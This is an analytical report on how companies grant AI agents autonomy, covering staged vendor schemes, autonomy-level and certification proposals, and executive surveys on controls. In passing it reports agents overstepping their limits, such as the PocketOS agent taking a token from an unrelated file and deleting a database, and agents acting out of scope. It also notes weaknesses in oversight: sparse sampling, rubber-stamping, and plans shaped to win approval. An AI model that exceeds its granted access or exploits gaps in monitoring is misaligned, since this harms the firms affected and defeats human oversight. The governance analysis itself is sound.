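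Automatic demotion is less reliable for the most trusted agents because it depends on detecting problems, and in MightyBot's Automate stage people check only samples. If they check 1% of 4,000 daily decisions, they see 40. An error that affects one decision in 1,000 would occur four times a day but appear in the sample only about once every 25 days.

None of the three schemes has an independent judge, so the company that wants the agent deployed decides what counts as an error, who looks for errors and when the record is good enough. The vendor supplies the measurement tools and benefits when the agent does more.

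### What vendors publish about their agents

Buyers could start with more confidence if vendors published their own safety tests, but few do. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded what the developers of 30 widely used agents had disclosed by the end of 2025. They found no internal safety results for 25 of the agents and no information about outside testing for 23. Only four had a system card, a document describing tests and risks, for the agent itself rather than just the model inside it.

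Safety information is scarcest for the agents that businesses buy. The researchers looked for eight kinds of safety information about each agent, a total of 240 items, and found nothing for 135. For enterprise agents, 66% of the items were missing, compared with 44% for chat assistants. Enterprise vendors tended to offer certificates of data security instead. HubSpot, for example, disclosed that a named company had tested the security of its Breeze agents, but not the methods or results.

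According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, developers had published safety evaluations of four of the 13 agents at the highest levels of autonomy, a rate only somewhat better than for the other agents.

Staufer and colleagues relied on public information and correspondence with developers and did not test the agents, so a blank entry doesn't prove that a vendor ran no tests. Some vendors may share results with customers privately. The Index is also almost a year old. Anthropic has since published its data on auto mode, in August 2026, and other vendors may have added results too. Still, nine of the 30 agents had published scores on capability tests, so some developers were willing to report results that helped sell the product.

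Even with better disclosure, customers would still need to trial an agent at their own company. Staufer and colleagues point out that an enterprise agent is made partly by the platform and partly by the business that configures it. HubSpot can't test an agent against a returns policy it has never seen, and the customer can't inspect the model.

### When staging works well

Even a short trial is good at finding unreliable agents. An agent that fails on 10% of its actions has a 0.5% chance of completing 50 without an error. The agent can do little harm during the trial because it has few permissions or a person approves its riskier actions. Each correction also shows the company where its instructions are unclear. If the company gave the agent full access on the first day, it would learn about these problems from its customers instead.

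Autonomy granted in stages is also easier to reverse than autonomy granted in a single decision. To withdraw an agent's authority, someone usually has to admit a mistake and disrupt a process that colleagues rely on. But under AWS's rules the permissions shrink automatically, and MightyBot can return one type of loan to full review while the others continue.

Not every agent has to become fully autonomous. In an article on processing claims for public benefits, AWS says that most agents in production don't start out fully autonomous "and many won't", and that most stay at supervised autonomy for a long time. MightyBot says much the same about complex work. AWS also grants autonomy in stages to its own security agent, Continuum. GeekWire's *Amazon unveils new AI agents* reports that Continuum starts in a supervised "learn mode" and earns the right to act alone.

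The bar would be more convincing if it rose with the possible loss. Under the earlier cost model, a firm that bears the whole loss and pays $2 per review should keep reviewing until it can show that bad refunds are rare enough for their size. That takes a number of clean reviews equal to three times the loss from one bad refund, divided by the cost of a review.

| Largest refund without review | Clean reviews needed | Time at 200 a day |
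|---|---|---|
| $50 | 75 | Under half a day |
| $500 | 750 | About 4 days |
| $5,000 | 7,500 | About 38 days |
| $20,000 | 30,000 | 150 days |

The firm could let the agent pay small refunds almost immediately and still be strict about large ones. To justify each limit, it would have to count only refunds close to that limit, since success with $20 refunds shows little about how the agent would handle a fraudster who wants $20,000. Large refunds are rarer, so the later steps would take longer than the table suggests, and some might never be worth completing. AWS's gateway can already enforce such limits because it checks each request's details, including the amount.

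A ladder like this also answers the reasonable objection that people will avoid strict evidence requirements. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) describes an AWS report based on interviews with 154 executives. Some teams stopped asking for permission when approval for a two-week experiment took a month. The report recommends treating an agent's introduction "like probation for a new hire", starting it under human approval and widening its autonomy once it proves reliable.

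MightyBot's material also compares an agent to a new employee, but the comparison is only partly apt. An employee who misunderstands a rule makes a few dozen bad decisions before a colleague notices, while an agent can make thousands. Unlike an employee's, an agent's behavior can also change sharply overnight when its model changes.

### Proof in place of a track record

In December 2026 AWS began to offer mathematical proof as evidence that an agent's actions comply with a company's rules. Its new service, Greenlight, translates the rules from ordinary language into formal logic and checks the agent's actions against them. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that AWS released it as a preview and presents it as a way to avoid the delays of human review. Amazon's *2026 AWS re:Invent News Brief* (2026) says the proofs let organisations using agents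 "confidently run them autonomously."

A proof is much better than a track record for a rule that logic can express. If the equipment firm requires approval for refunds above $500, a valid proof covers every possible refund, so the firm doesn't need to watch 30,000 of them. Greenlight can also find gaps in the rules. Millward (2026), in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*, mentions combinations of access that together allow an action nobody intended, which is roughly how the PocketOS agent came to delete a database.

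However, a proof that an agent follows its rules does not show that the rules are good enough. A $400 refund to an impostor complies with the $500 limit. The firm could add a rule that the agent must verify the customer's identity. Greenlight could then check that the agent did so, but not that the customer was telling the truth.

The rules may also be wrong. Mzekandaba reports that Greenlight drafts some from a company's documents and infers others from its agents' past behavior. If the refund agent has been skipping an identity check for months, the software might treat that as normal practice, and someone who knows the business would have to notice the mistake. According to Millward, Garman told AWS's resellers that customers need their help with this work, and that it would let customers "go faster and build trusted agents". A reseller who earns fees from deployments would then help write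 the rules that determine when an agent can act without a reviewer.

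## Autonomy levels and certificates proposed by researchers

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose that an outside body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. This body would mainly test whether the agent involves its user as much as the developer promises. The vendors' schemes have no such independent judge. Researchers at ExxonMobil published a different scheme in July 2026, in which the company itself uses a risk review to decide how much of an agent's ability to use. Neither proposal specifies how much evidence an agent must produce before people stop checking its work.

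### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user, and they name each level after the user's remaining role. Their example is an agent that researches the economic effects of generative AI. The table applies the levels to an agent that handles suppliers' invoices for the kitchen-equipment firm.

| Level | User's role | How the agent would handle invoices | Control the user must have |
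|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | An employee plans the work and asks the agent to read or match single invoices | The agent acts only on request or after approval |
| L2 | Collaborator | The two divide the invoices, and the employee can edit or take over the agent's share | A way to pass control back and forth, and a shared view of progress |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent does most of the work but asks whom to pay first when cash is short | A way to give detailed feedback as well as approval |
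| L4 | Approver | The agent pays alone but stops in certain cases, such as new bank details | Approval prompts, with conditions the user can set |
| L5 | Observer | The agent pays everything, and the employee can read the log | An emergency off switch |

The developer chooses the autonomy level, and the same model with the same tools could work at any of the five. Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from capability, which is how well the agent performs, and from agency, which depends largely on its tools. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has high autonomy and low agency. A firm can therefore buy a better model and keep the approvals, even if a vendor presents fewer approvals as the natural result of a better model.

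The levels are a weaker guide to safety than they seem, partly because the "user" can be another AI agent. If a purchasing agent asks the invoice agent to pay a supplier and then approves the payment, the invoice agent is at L4 even though no person has seen the payment. A human approver may not add much safety either. In their 2026 paper on oversight, Mitchell and colleagues criticise such scales for leaving out the mental work that each new role demands. Feng and colleagues list how to prevent "meaningless rubber stamping" as an open question for L4.

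### How certification would work

To get a certificate, a developer would give the certifying body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a structured argument that the agent stays at or below a stated level. The body would run private tests and either issue the certificate or ask for changes. Feng and colleagues suggest that the issuer could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as the AI evaluator METR, or a for-profit company. A company paid by developers would have a reason to be lenient, though an insurer would at least lose money if it certified agents carelessly.

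The certificate lapses when the agent's model, prompts, tools or operating environment change, and it has no expiry date. AWS's published triggers for new tests, by contrast, don't include a change of model. Minor updates could get a faster review, but a developer who updates an agent every week would still have to renew the certificate every week. If a customer connects a new tool, someone also has to notice that the certificate no longer applies.

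Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation" to determine an agent's autonomy level. The agent first attempts a set of tasks without help, and is rated L5 if its accuracy or completion rate reaches a threshold. If it falls short, it repeats the tasks while a tester approves or rejects its actions, as an L4 user would. If needed, the tester then adds the kind of advice an L3 user gives, and so on until the agent reaches the threshold. Its level corresponds to the least help it needed to reach the threshold.

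They give no value for *T*. If it were 95%, an agent that paid 95% of the test invoices correctly would count as L5, even if the other 5% of payments went to impostors. The test also mixes ability with design, which the framework was meant to separate. An agent that seldom asks for help and makes many mistakes might pass only with a tester's advice, so the test would place it at L3 even though it would still seldom ask for help at work.

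A certificate requires less proof for more autonomy, because it sets a ceiling and the developer has to prove only that the agent goes no higher. At L1, the developer must prove that the agent never acts uninvited, which is demanding. At L5, the claim is true of every agent because there is no higher level. Feng and colleagues do suggest more rigorous tests of planning for agents at L4 and L5, and say an autonomy case could support a wider argument that an agent is safe.

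A certificate would be more useful for confirming a specific promise, such as that the agent always asks before paying into a new bank account. A certifier could check this with staged invoices, much as AWS tests agents with honeypots.

Feng and colleagues outline this procedure but do not report a trial of it. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) proposes a similar licence issued by outside auditors, but acknowledges that it has not specified the tests or the rules for renewing and revoking the licence. The levels have been easier to adopt than the certificates. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, built them into a risk-scoring tool for companies, but the person who fills in the form selects the level. As a safeguard against choosing too low a level, the tool places any agent with full authority to execute transactions in the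 highest risk tier, whatever its autonomy level. The recommended controls for that tier include validation by a third party.

### Ability and authority at ExxonMobil

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, object that Feng's levels give a company no procedure for judging an agent's abilities or the consequences of its mistakes. They use two scales instead. Capability runs from C1, a tool that returns a result when someone calls it, to C5, a system that could run a whole operation. Allowed autonomy runs from A1 to A5 and depends on what the company authorises. They compare the distinction to employment, where someone may be able to do a task but still need a manager's approval.

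At A1, a person calls the agent for one task at a time. At A2, the agent only advises. At A3, it carries out a workflow under supervision. At A4, it pursues a goal within preset limits, and nobody approves its individual steps. At A5, the company delegates authority itself, and people only set policy. An agent's capability level caps its autonomy level, so a C3 agent can't go above A3.

The decision flowchart starts with capability. Reviewers then weigh impact, reversibility, accountability and mitigation to decide whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, they consider a lower autonomy level. If even A1 is too risky, the company should redesign the application before deploying it.

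Suppose the kitchen-equipment firm wants an agent to "clear this month's invoices". The agent finds the purchase orders, chases missing delivery notes and schedules bank transfers. Because it plans several steps towards a goal and coordinates several tools, it is C4, and A4 is the highest level available. The firm might compare A4 with A3 like this:

| Consideration | A4: nobody approves individual payments | A3: an employee supervises |
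|---|---|---|
| Impact | A forged invoice could cost $20,000 | The loss could be as large, but an employee may spot the forgery first |
| Reversibility | Poor once the money reaches the fraudster | Good while the payment waits in a queue |
| Accountability | The finance director answers for payments nobody approved | The employee who releases the payments answers for them |
| Mitigation | Payment limits and a list of approved suppliers | The same, plus a two-day hold when bank details change |

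The firm would probably reject A4 and accept A3. If its bank couldn't hold payments and nobody had time to supervise, the firm would move down to A2, where the agent recommends payments and an employee makes them.

This is a sensible way to organise the discussion, but the answer depends on what the firm considers acceptable. Zheng and colleagues use ExxonMobil's existing risk questionnaires for that step and advise readers to use their own. A3 is also very broad. Its actions must be explicitly approved, reversible, or accompanied by mitigation. An agent that asks before every payment and one that pays without asking after a two-day hold could both be A3, although only the first has an approval gate.

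Unlike Feng and colleagues, the ExxonMobil team describes two systems in use. The first finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. Each of its component agents is C3, but the whole system is C4 because together they can diagnose and repair a gap. ExxonMobil runs it at A3 because an uncontrolled repair job could corrupt data that other systems need. The second helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is C3 but runs at A2, where it only advises, because nobody can undo a wrong equipment choice once the equipment is down a well, and there is no independent record to check the system's answers against.

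In both cases the company gave the agent less autonomy than it was able to use. Zheng and colleagues publish no error rates for either system and no figures on how often supervisors catch mistakes. They say a company could move the data system between A2 and A3 as its rollback improves and "operational confidence grows", but they don't say how to measure that confidence. Their scheme gives managers a good reason to refuse authority to an agent that is merely capable, but no test for when to grant it. Zheng and colleagues also want the scheme to help organisations "move faster and safer" in deploying agents.

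### Levels borrowed from cars

Engineers were grading levels of automation long before AI agents existed. Liu and colleagues trace the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea equipment. The best-known scale today is J3016, from the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE), which has six levels of driving automation from 0 (none) to 5 (full).

A central concept in J3016 is the operational design domain, which *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) describes as the limits within which a driving system operates. According to *Defining AI-Native Systems* (2026), a Level 4 car is fully autonomous only inside such a domain, which is defined by geography, weather and road type. The same paper distinguishes Level 3 from Level 4 by who takes over when something goes wrong, not by driving skill. A Level 4 car must reach a safe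 state with no human available.

Autonomy levels appeal to agent researchers because they offer a shared vocabulary. According to *A Survey of Data Agents* (2025), "self-driving" had covered everything from driver assistance to high autonomy until J3016 gave manufacturers, regulators and insurers a common language. Agent scales have not yet provided one. A buyer who asks for an "A3" agent could get one that works under supervision, as at ExxonMobil, or one that carries out consequential actions on its own within set limits, as in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026).

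The deeper problem is that enterprise agents, unlike cars, have no fixed operating domain. An agent's access can expand as soon as an employee connects it to the payroll system, and the PocketOS agent extended its own access by finding a token in an unrelated file.

A self-driving car in trouble can often pull over, but many AI agents have no equivalent. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) says the driving levels cannot be applied mechanically to agents, and it replaces the safe stop with rollback to a stable state. Rollback is of little use once a payment has gone out. An agent also has to recognise that a task is beyond it in order to hand over in time. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), which studied agents that could send email and run commands, concluded that those agents could not reliably recognise this. Newer models may be better at it, but a company would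 need to test them before relying on this ability.

Zheng and colleagues add that driving levels tend to combine what a system can do with what it may do. A company can still make the analogy more accurate by giving its agent an operating domain, which means fixing its tools, accounts and payment limits and enforcing them outside the model, as AWS's gateway does. Feng's rule that a new tool invalidates the certificate serves the same purpose. But many cars of one model drive on similar roads, so their test results accumulate. The invoice agent works with one firm's suppliers and payment rules, so good results at another firm are much weaker evidence of how it will perform.

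### Proposals that ask for more evidence

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* endorses the idea behind staged autonomy, that agents should earn autonomy instead of receiving it by default. It says developers should use performance data to decide when to relax approval requirements, but it does not specify what evidence would be sufficient.

*Soei* (2026) proposes a scheme for coding agents that attaches required evidence to each autonomy level. An agent must verify or flag every claim it makes about its work before it can hand back edits without approval at every step. To merge and deploy code unattended, it needs signed records of where each piece of code came from and a log that others can replay. Authority applies to one class of task at a time, and an agent loses it automatically if a model upgrade worsens its results. The scheme handles model changes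 better than the vendors' schemes do, but several of its thresholds are "targets" without values.

*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) requires more test scenarios and a higher pass mark at each level of autonomy, but lets engineers choose both numbers. *EnterpriseVal* (2026) bases the amount of testing on both autonomy and the consequences of an error. For example, a tool in its pilot that drafts credit memos needs demanding tests even though people edit the drafts. Considering consequences as well as autonomy is the better principle for invoices, as it was for refunds.

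deVadoss (2026), in *Designing Intelligent Enterprise Agents*, wants a contract for each agent that lists its required tests and acceptance thresholds. On 10,000 enterprise tasks, the proposed design succeeded safely 70.6% of the time, against 45.2% for a single agent. This is evidence about how to organise agents. It does not show when an agent at one level is ready for the next.

It makes sense for each company to set its own thresholds, since a wrong payment costs some firms more than others. But a company in a hurry can then choose easy ones, as with AWS's template. It can also misread its own data. Mitchell and colleagues warn that when reviewers disagree with an agent less and less often, they may be deferring to it rather than seeing better work. MightyBot's override rate has this weakness. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that nobody who benefits from an approval should give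 it, which would exclude many of the managers who now decide when an agent is ready.

### Whether to build fully autonomous agents at all

Some researchers think no amount of evidence should move an agent to the top level. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, define an agent at this level as one that can write and run its own code beyond predefined constraints. They reviewed research, products, industry surveys and news to identify the benefits and harms of agents, and concluded that risks to people grow as users give up control.

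Their most specific argument concerns security. At lower levels, developers control which code an agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes and runs new code can create breaches that nobody foresaw. They also cite a 1980 false alarm in which US computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems. They found no clear benefit from full autonomy that would justify such risks, and prefer agents that leave people some control.

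The review identifies ways autonomy can cause harm but doesn't measure how often each occurs or compare agents with the people they would replace. It supports a strong presumption against full autonomy where mistakes are catastrophic, but it is less persuasive about an agent confined to a test environment.

Feng and colleagues accept that the risks of L5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases, but see possible exceptions in closed environments, or where the material is so complex that a user's input would make the result worse. Others defend fully autonomous systems by arguing that they could offset human error, or that artificial general intelligence could help with problems such as hunger and climate change. In their 2025 paper, Mitchell and colleagues respond that people should keep some control even over a system that capable.

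Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, agree with the ban but define full autonomy as the ability to develop one's own objectives without responsible human oversight. Bans based on these different definitions would cover very different agents. An invoice agent that pays every bill using fixed tools, and that its user can only switch off, is at L5, Feng's top level. Neither ban would cover it because it sets no objectives and writes no code, yet it could pay an impostor $20,000. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) says that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, but Feng and colleagues had placed two research systems at L5 by June 2025.

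A practical objection is that involving people may not give them control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends human involvement where errors could do serious harm, as in finance, but warns that it is often impractical and that people tend to trust AI systems too much. Mitchell and colleagues strengthen this objection to their own earlier advice in their 2026 paper, which argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". They still reject the idea that better-aligned models will make reviewers unnecessary, because training models on tired reviewers' approvals may teach agents to write plans that are easy to approve. They propose supporting reviewers better, with measures including breaks, rotation and regular practice at doing the work without AI.

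In *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, Osogami (2025) proposes limiting how long an agent can act without supervision instead of banning one type of agent. In the simplest version of this staged autonomy, an agent may take *T* steps in a row only if experience has shown that sequences of up to *T* − 1 steps carry very low risk. Osogami is mainly concerned with human extinction and assumes that developers have already excluded actions that are harmful on their own. Few companies could assume this about their agents. PocketOS, for example, lost its database to a single command.

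## Whether stronger controls slow agents down or free them to do more

Osogami, like most of the other researchers, treats controls as limits on what an agent may do. Yet organisations with stronger controls seem to let their agents do more. The main evidence is a survey of 1,754 senior business and government leaders by the research company Oxford Economics and by EY, which sells auditing, assurance and risk consulting. EY announced the results under the title *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026), which gives readers a business reason to buy such services.

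### The 6% with full controls

EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) reports that 41% of respondents said agents at their organisations had authority to make or approve material business decisions. Agents could start a financial transaction at 21% of organisations, and sign and carry out a contract at 19%. Only 6% had what EY calls an "agentic chain of control", meaning monitoring, detection and recovery across most or all of their agents. At least 35% therefore let agents make or approve material decisions without the full chain.

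Almost every respondent (99%) reported at least one problem or near miss in the previous year that someone had to step in to fix. EY did not assess severity, so a misfiled support ticket counts the same as a deleted database. A survey of 2,000 technology executives by IBM (2026), which sells cloud services, AI and consulting, gives some idea of severity. Organisations had an average of 54 agent incidents a year that needed human correction, and 17% of incidents, or about nine a year per organisation, took more than four hours to contain.

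EY compared the organisations that had the full chain of control with all the others.

| EY survey, December 2026 | Full chain of control | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to let agents handle financial transactions without prior approval | 54% | 33% |
| Willing to let agents handle regulatory filings without prior approval | 46% | 24% |
| Stopped every incorrect action from taking effect (organisations that had seen one) | 77% | 62% |
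| Name time or cost savings on tasks as a leading benefit | 64% | 39% |
| Put efficiency gains into new products, services or business models | 60% | 50% |
| Put efficiency gains into technology or business transformation | 65% | 53% |

Six per cent of the sample is about 105 organisations. For a random sample, the margin of error on the 21-point gap in financial transactions would be about ten points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The 15-point gap in stopping incorrect actions is less certain, because it covers only organisations that had seen an incorrect action. That gap would exceed the margin of error if about 33 or more of the 105 had seen one.

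The group with the full chain of controls is so small that it makes up less than a tenth of the organisations willing to let agents handle financial transactions without prior approval. About 57 organisations with the full chain were willing, as were about 540 without it. Strong controls may still affect how much autonomy a company grants, but most companies ready to drop this approval haven't waited for them.

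Some of this willingness is still hypothetical. The figures imply that about 34% of all the organisations were willing to drop prior approval for financial transactions, but only 21% had agents that could initiate one.

### Do the controls make autonomy safer?

Stronger controls could free agents to do more. If the kitchen-equipment firm can notice a bad refund within minutes and recall the payment, it loses less by letting the agent pay without asking. The 77% and 62% figures are EY's most direct evidence that this happens in practice, but they are hard to interpret because they depend on how many incorrect actions each organisation had to stop.

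Suppose every organisation has a 95.3% chance of stopping each incorrect action. One that faces ten has a 62% chance of stopping them all, and one that faces five or six has about a 77% chance. The organisations with full controls might therefore be no better at stopping incorrect actions and have faced only about half as many. If they run more agents than the others, the comparison may instead understate how well they stop incorrect actions. An organisation that faces 20 needs a 98.7% chance of stopping each one to have a 77% chance of stopping them all.

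Poor monitoring also makes an organisation look better, because a company that watches only a few of its agents can honestly report that it stopped every incorrect action it knows about. The 62% is therefore probably too generous. But the same executives described both their controls and their results, and those who are proud of their controls may remember fewer failures.

In IBM's June survey, organisations that built controls into their AI systems had 25% fewer incidents than those that relied on manual governance, and deployed 16 times as many agents. This result is also ambiguous, because IBM did not specify in its announcement whether the 25% is per organisation or per agent. If it is per organisation, each agent caused about 95% fewer incidents, which seems too large an effect for controls alone. If it is per agent, the organisations with built-in controls had 12 times as many incidents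 in total.

### Controls as a licence

Managers may treat a monitoring system as permission to remove approval gates, much as a driver with better brakes may follow the car in front more closely. The extra autonomy may then offset the safety that the system added. Vendors' staged schemes rely on a similar trade, replacing approvals with monitoring as an agent moves to higher levels of autonomy.

EY's figures allow a rough estimate of how far the extra autonomy would offset the safety benefit of full controls. Suppose that, within each group, the organisations willing to drop approval for financial transactions let incorrect actions through as often as the rest. Of every 100 organisations with full controls, 54 would be willing, and 23% of those, or about 12, would have let at least one incorrect action take effect. Of every 100 others, 33 would be willing, and 38% of those, or about 13, would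 have let at least one through. The greater willingness almost exactly cancels the better containment. The real balance could be quite different, because these figures count willing organisations rather than payments.

The exchange can save a company money even when it increases losses from errors. In the refund example, an attentive reviewer checks 10,000 refunds for $20,000 and stops four of the five bad ones, which leaves a loss of $20,000. Suppose the equipment firm replaces the reviewer with automatic monitoring that costs five cents a refund and stops 70% of the bad ones. Its expected loss rises to $30,000, but the monitoring costs only $500, so the firm saves $9,500 overall if it bears the whole loss. If its customers bear part of the loss, the firm saves even more.

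### Well-run companies may do both

A company with good engineers and a large budget can afford strong controls and also find more work for agents. Controls and autonomy would then be correlated without either causing the other. EconoTimes similarly cautions that the survey shows an association between controls and savings, not that controls caused the savings.

The reinvestment figures offer a rough test of this explanation. Organisations with full controls were ten points more likely to spend their efficiency gains on new products, although monitoring agents gives a company no obvious reason to do so. These organisations seem to differ from the others more generally, perhaps in ambition or management. But the gaps in willingness to drop approvals are about twice as large as the gaps in reinvestment, so general differences may not be the whole explanation.

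The same pattern is more extreme in a later IBM survey, *Chief AI Officers See Where AI Creates Value* (2026), which covers 1,667 executives in charge of AI. It identifies a "high-impact" group whose organisations report stronger results. In this group, 96% said AI outputs could trigger actions autonomously, compared with 40% of the others. They were also nearly four times as likely to say they could quickly pause, adjust or redirect AI systems without disrupting operations.

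This is weaker evidence than it seems that stronger controls let a company move faster, because the same group also scored much higher than the others on other questions. In that group, 96% said they cut failing projects even when a senior executive sponsors them, compared with 46% of the others, and 95% said they reinvested productivity gains, compared with 44%. Such consistently high scores most likely have a general cause, such as good management or a tendency to describe one's own work favourably.

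In IBM's June survey, organisations with built-in controls had operating margins 18% higher than those that relied on manual governance, so they may have had more money for both agents and controls. General differences between companies probably explain much of EY's gap too. It is still plausible that controls reduce harm, but these surveys don't measure by how much.

### Data that would separate the explanations

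The explanations predict different things when a company adds full controls.

| Explanation | Loss per unreviewed action | Number of unreviewed actions |
|---|---|---|
| Controls make autonomy safer | Falls | Need not change |
| Controls serve as a licence | May fall or stay the same | Rises, perhaps before anyone has tested the controls |
| Well-run companies do both | Follows its earlier trend | Follows its earlier trend |

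A company with many branches could test these predictions by adding controls in some branches earlier than in others, much as the medical-device company did when it halved its target for AI queries. For the first few months, it would keep the agents' authority the same everywhere, so that any difference in losses between branches would be due to the controls. It would then let managers change what agents may do, and would count how many approval gates they removed. It would need logs of unreviewed actions and the cost of each mistake. It would also have to look equally hard for mistakes in every branch, because branches with better monitoring would otherwise seem to have more of them.

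EY could learn something with less effort from the answers it already has. Real-time oversight covered most or all agents at 52% of organisations, so at least 46%, or about 800 organisations, had this control but not the full chain. EY could check whether willingness to drop approvals rises with each extra control among organisations of similar size in the same industry. If it did, differences in general ability would be a less convincing explanation. Asking the same organisations again a year later would show whether the controls or the autonomy came first.

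### Controls that companies believe they have

All of this assumes that executives know what controls they have. Enterprise Management Associates surveyed 202 technology and security leaders, and the results suggest that many don't. Cequence Security, which sells protection for applications, APIs and AI agents, sponsored the survey. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that 94% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed. Only 32.7% used least privilege, which means giving each agent just the access its job requires. So at least 61% were confident without following the standard practice that would justify their confidence.

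In *AI governance gap*, Cequence concludes that only a third of enterprises have actually made sure. This slightly overstates the finding. Companies that didn't report least privilege could check access in some other way, and nobody inspected the systems of the third that did report it. Still, companies have less room for optimism when asked about a specific practice than when asked how confident they are. Christopher Steffen, who wrote the report, puts the gap "between what's written down and what's enforced."

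EY found a similar gap in an earlier survey of 202 senior AI decision-makers at US public companies with revenues of at least $1 billion. *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) reports that 98% had a formal AI governance policy, but 26% could not detect unauthorised agents in their systems. EY (2026) said when it announced the results in September that processes and controls were not keeping pace with autonomous systems.

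IBM also surveyed 3,221 executives in Europe and the Middle East. According to IBM's *Eight in Ten EMEA Enterprises Escalate AI Incidents to Board or C-Suite* (2026), 98% had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level, but only 37% had governance designed to scale with agents.

| Survey | Broad claim | Narrower question |
|---|---|---|
| Cequence, 2026 (Mascellino) | 94% at least somewhat confident that agents have no excess access | 33% use least privilege |
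| EY, September 2026 (Neely) | 98% have a formal policy | 26% cannot detect unauthorised agents |
| EY, December 2026 (EconoTimes) | 65% can halt an agent or revoke its access immediately | 6% have monitoring, detection and recovery across most or all agents |
| IBM, October 2026 | 98% have assigned responsibility at board level | 37% have governance designed to scale with agents |
| IBM, November 2026 | 73% have defined where human oversight is non-negotiable | 61% clearly define and consistently apply decision rights |

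The ability to halt an agent is of limited use because somebody first has to notice that something is wrong. In the Cequence survey, only 32.2% could detect and contain an out-of-scope action automatically within minutes, while 54.5% needed hours and manual work. Even minutes can be too slow, as PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds. About 47% of those surveyed also lacked a reliable inventory of their agents, so they may have been running agents they didn't know about and couldn't switch off.

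Deloitte, which sells auditing and consulting, asked a broader question in a survey of 3,235 business and technology leaders. Only 21% said they had a mature governance model for agents, which Deloitte describes as including clear limits on what agents may decide alone, real-time monitoring and complete audit trails. That share is well above EY's 6%, perhaps because a company can call its model mature without applying it to most of its agents. Deloitte argues that adding oversight later is likely to be slower and more expensive than building it first. That is plausible, but counting the companies with mature governance doesn't test it.

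EY's September survey comes closest to showing what happens when companies check their deployments. Among those that conducted a formal assurance review, 92% found problems, and Neely says the reviews changed deployment decisions. EY sells such reviews, so it benefits from this result, and the problems could range from a missing document to an agent with access to payroll. Still, if nearly every company that conducts a review finds problems, an unreviewed company's confidence is weak evidence that its controls work.

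Companies often leave their AI governance unchanged even after serious incidents. In IBM's October survey, 80% of executives said an AI incident had reached their board or senior leadership in the past year, and only 40% of those organisations changed their AI governance policy or framework in response. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds*, points out that these figures come from executives' reports, not an independent audit. Some of the companies that made no policy change may have fixed a faulty permission without needing one.

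### Pressure for faster sign-off

Most managers who want AI approved faster also want better control over it. The consulting firm Avanade, which helps companies adopt Microsoft's technology, sponsored a survey of 3,600 decision-makers at companies with revenues above $500 million. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *87% say their AI controls need to work better* that 87% thought their company had to authorise AI initiatives faster to stay competitive. Of that group, 91% also wanted a more effective way to approve, monitor and control AI, so about 79% of all respondents wanted both.

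Demand for better control seems to be weaker among respondents who did not ask for faster authorisation. The figures imply that roughly 60% of them wanted better control, compared with 87% of all respondents. People who want speed may have seen more of what goes wrong. They may also just be more inclined to agree with survey statements, and asking for both speed and control required no trade-off.

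When asked about priorities, which requires more of a choice, 45% placed strong governance, access controls and responsible use among their highest, while 26% said the same of deploying AI as quickly as possible. But in EY's September survey, 47% said their organisation had bypassed its governance process for an urgent deployment. The true share could be higher, since decision-makers have little reason to invent a bypass. In *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance*, Gonzalez (2026) describes such human compliance risks as a critical weakness.

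Delays are common, though the surveys exaggerate how common. In IBM's November survey, 75% said governance, risk or compliance delayed AI-driven action. EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (2026) cites a survey of 1,200 business leaders by OneTrust, which sells governance software, in which governance requirements had slowed or complicated at least one AI initiative at 96% of organisations in the past year. If a company runs 30 initiatives and each has a one-in-ten chance of being affected, the chance that at least one is affected is 96%, so OneTrust's figure could be true even if nine in ten initiatives went ahead undisturbed. None of these surveys measured how many days a review adds, which a company needs to know to judge whether the review is worthwhile.

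Companies also disagree about what to do when they want to deploy before their governance is ready. In IBM's October survey, 56% continued within agreed risk limits while governance caught up, and 33% delayed. Continuing can be reasonable if the limits are enforced, such as a $50 cap built into the payment system, but a company whose limits exist only in a policy document has deployed early without effective limits.

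Slow reviews can also weaken control. OneTrust found that 33% of respondents had seen staff turn to unapproved AI when official tools or processes took too long. An agent that an employee sets up privately goes through no approval, and the company may not know it exists. A faster review that employees use could therefore prevent more harm than a thorough one they avoid.

In the Avanade survey, 46% of companies that had deployed or scaled AI at speed reported security, privacy, regulatory or compliance problems, and 25% reported a loss of visibility, control or agent permissions. Pogorelec gives no figures for slower companies, so these results don't show how much speed contributed to these problems.

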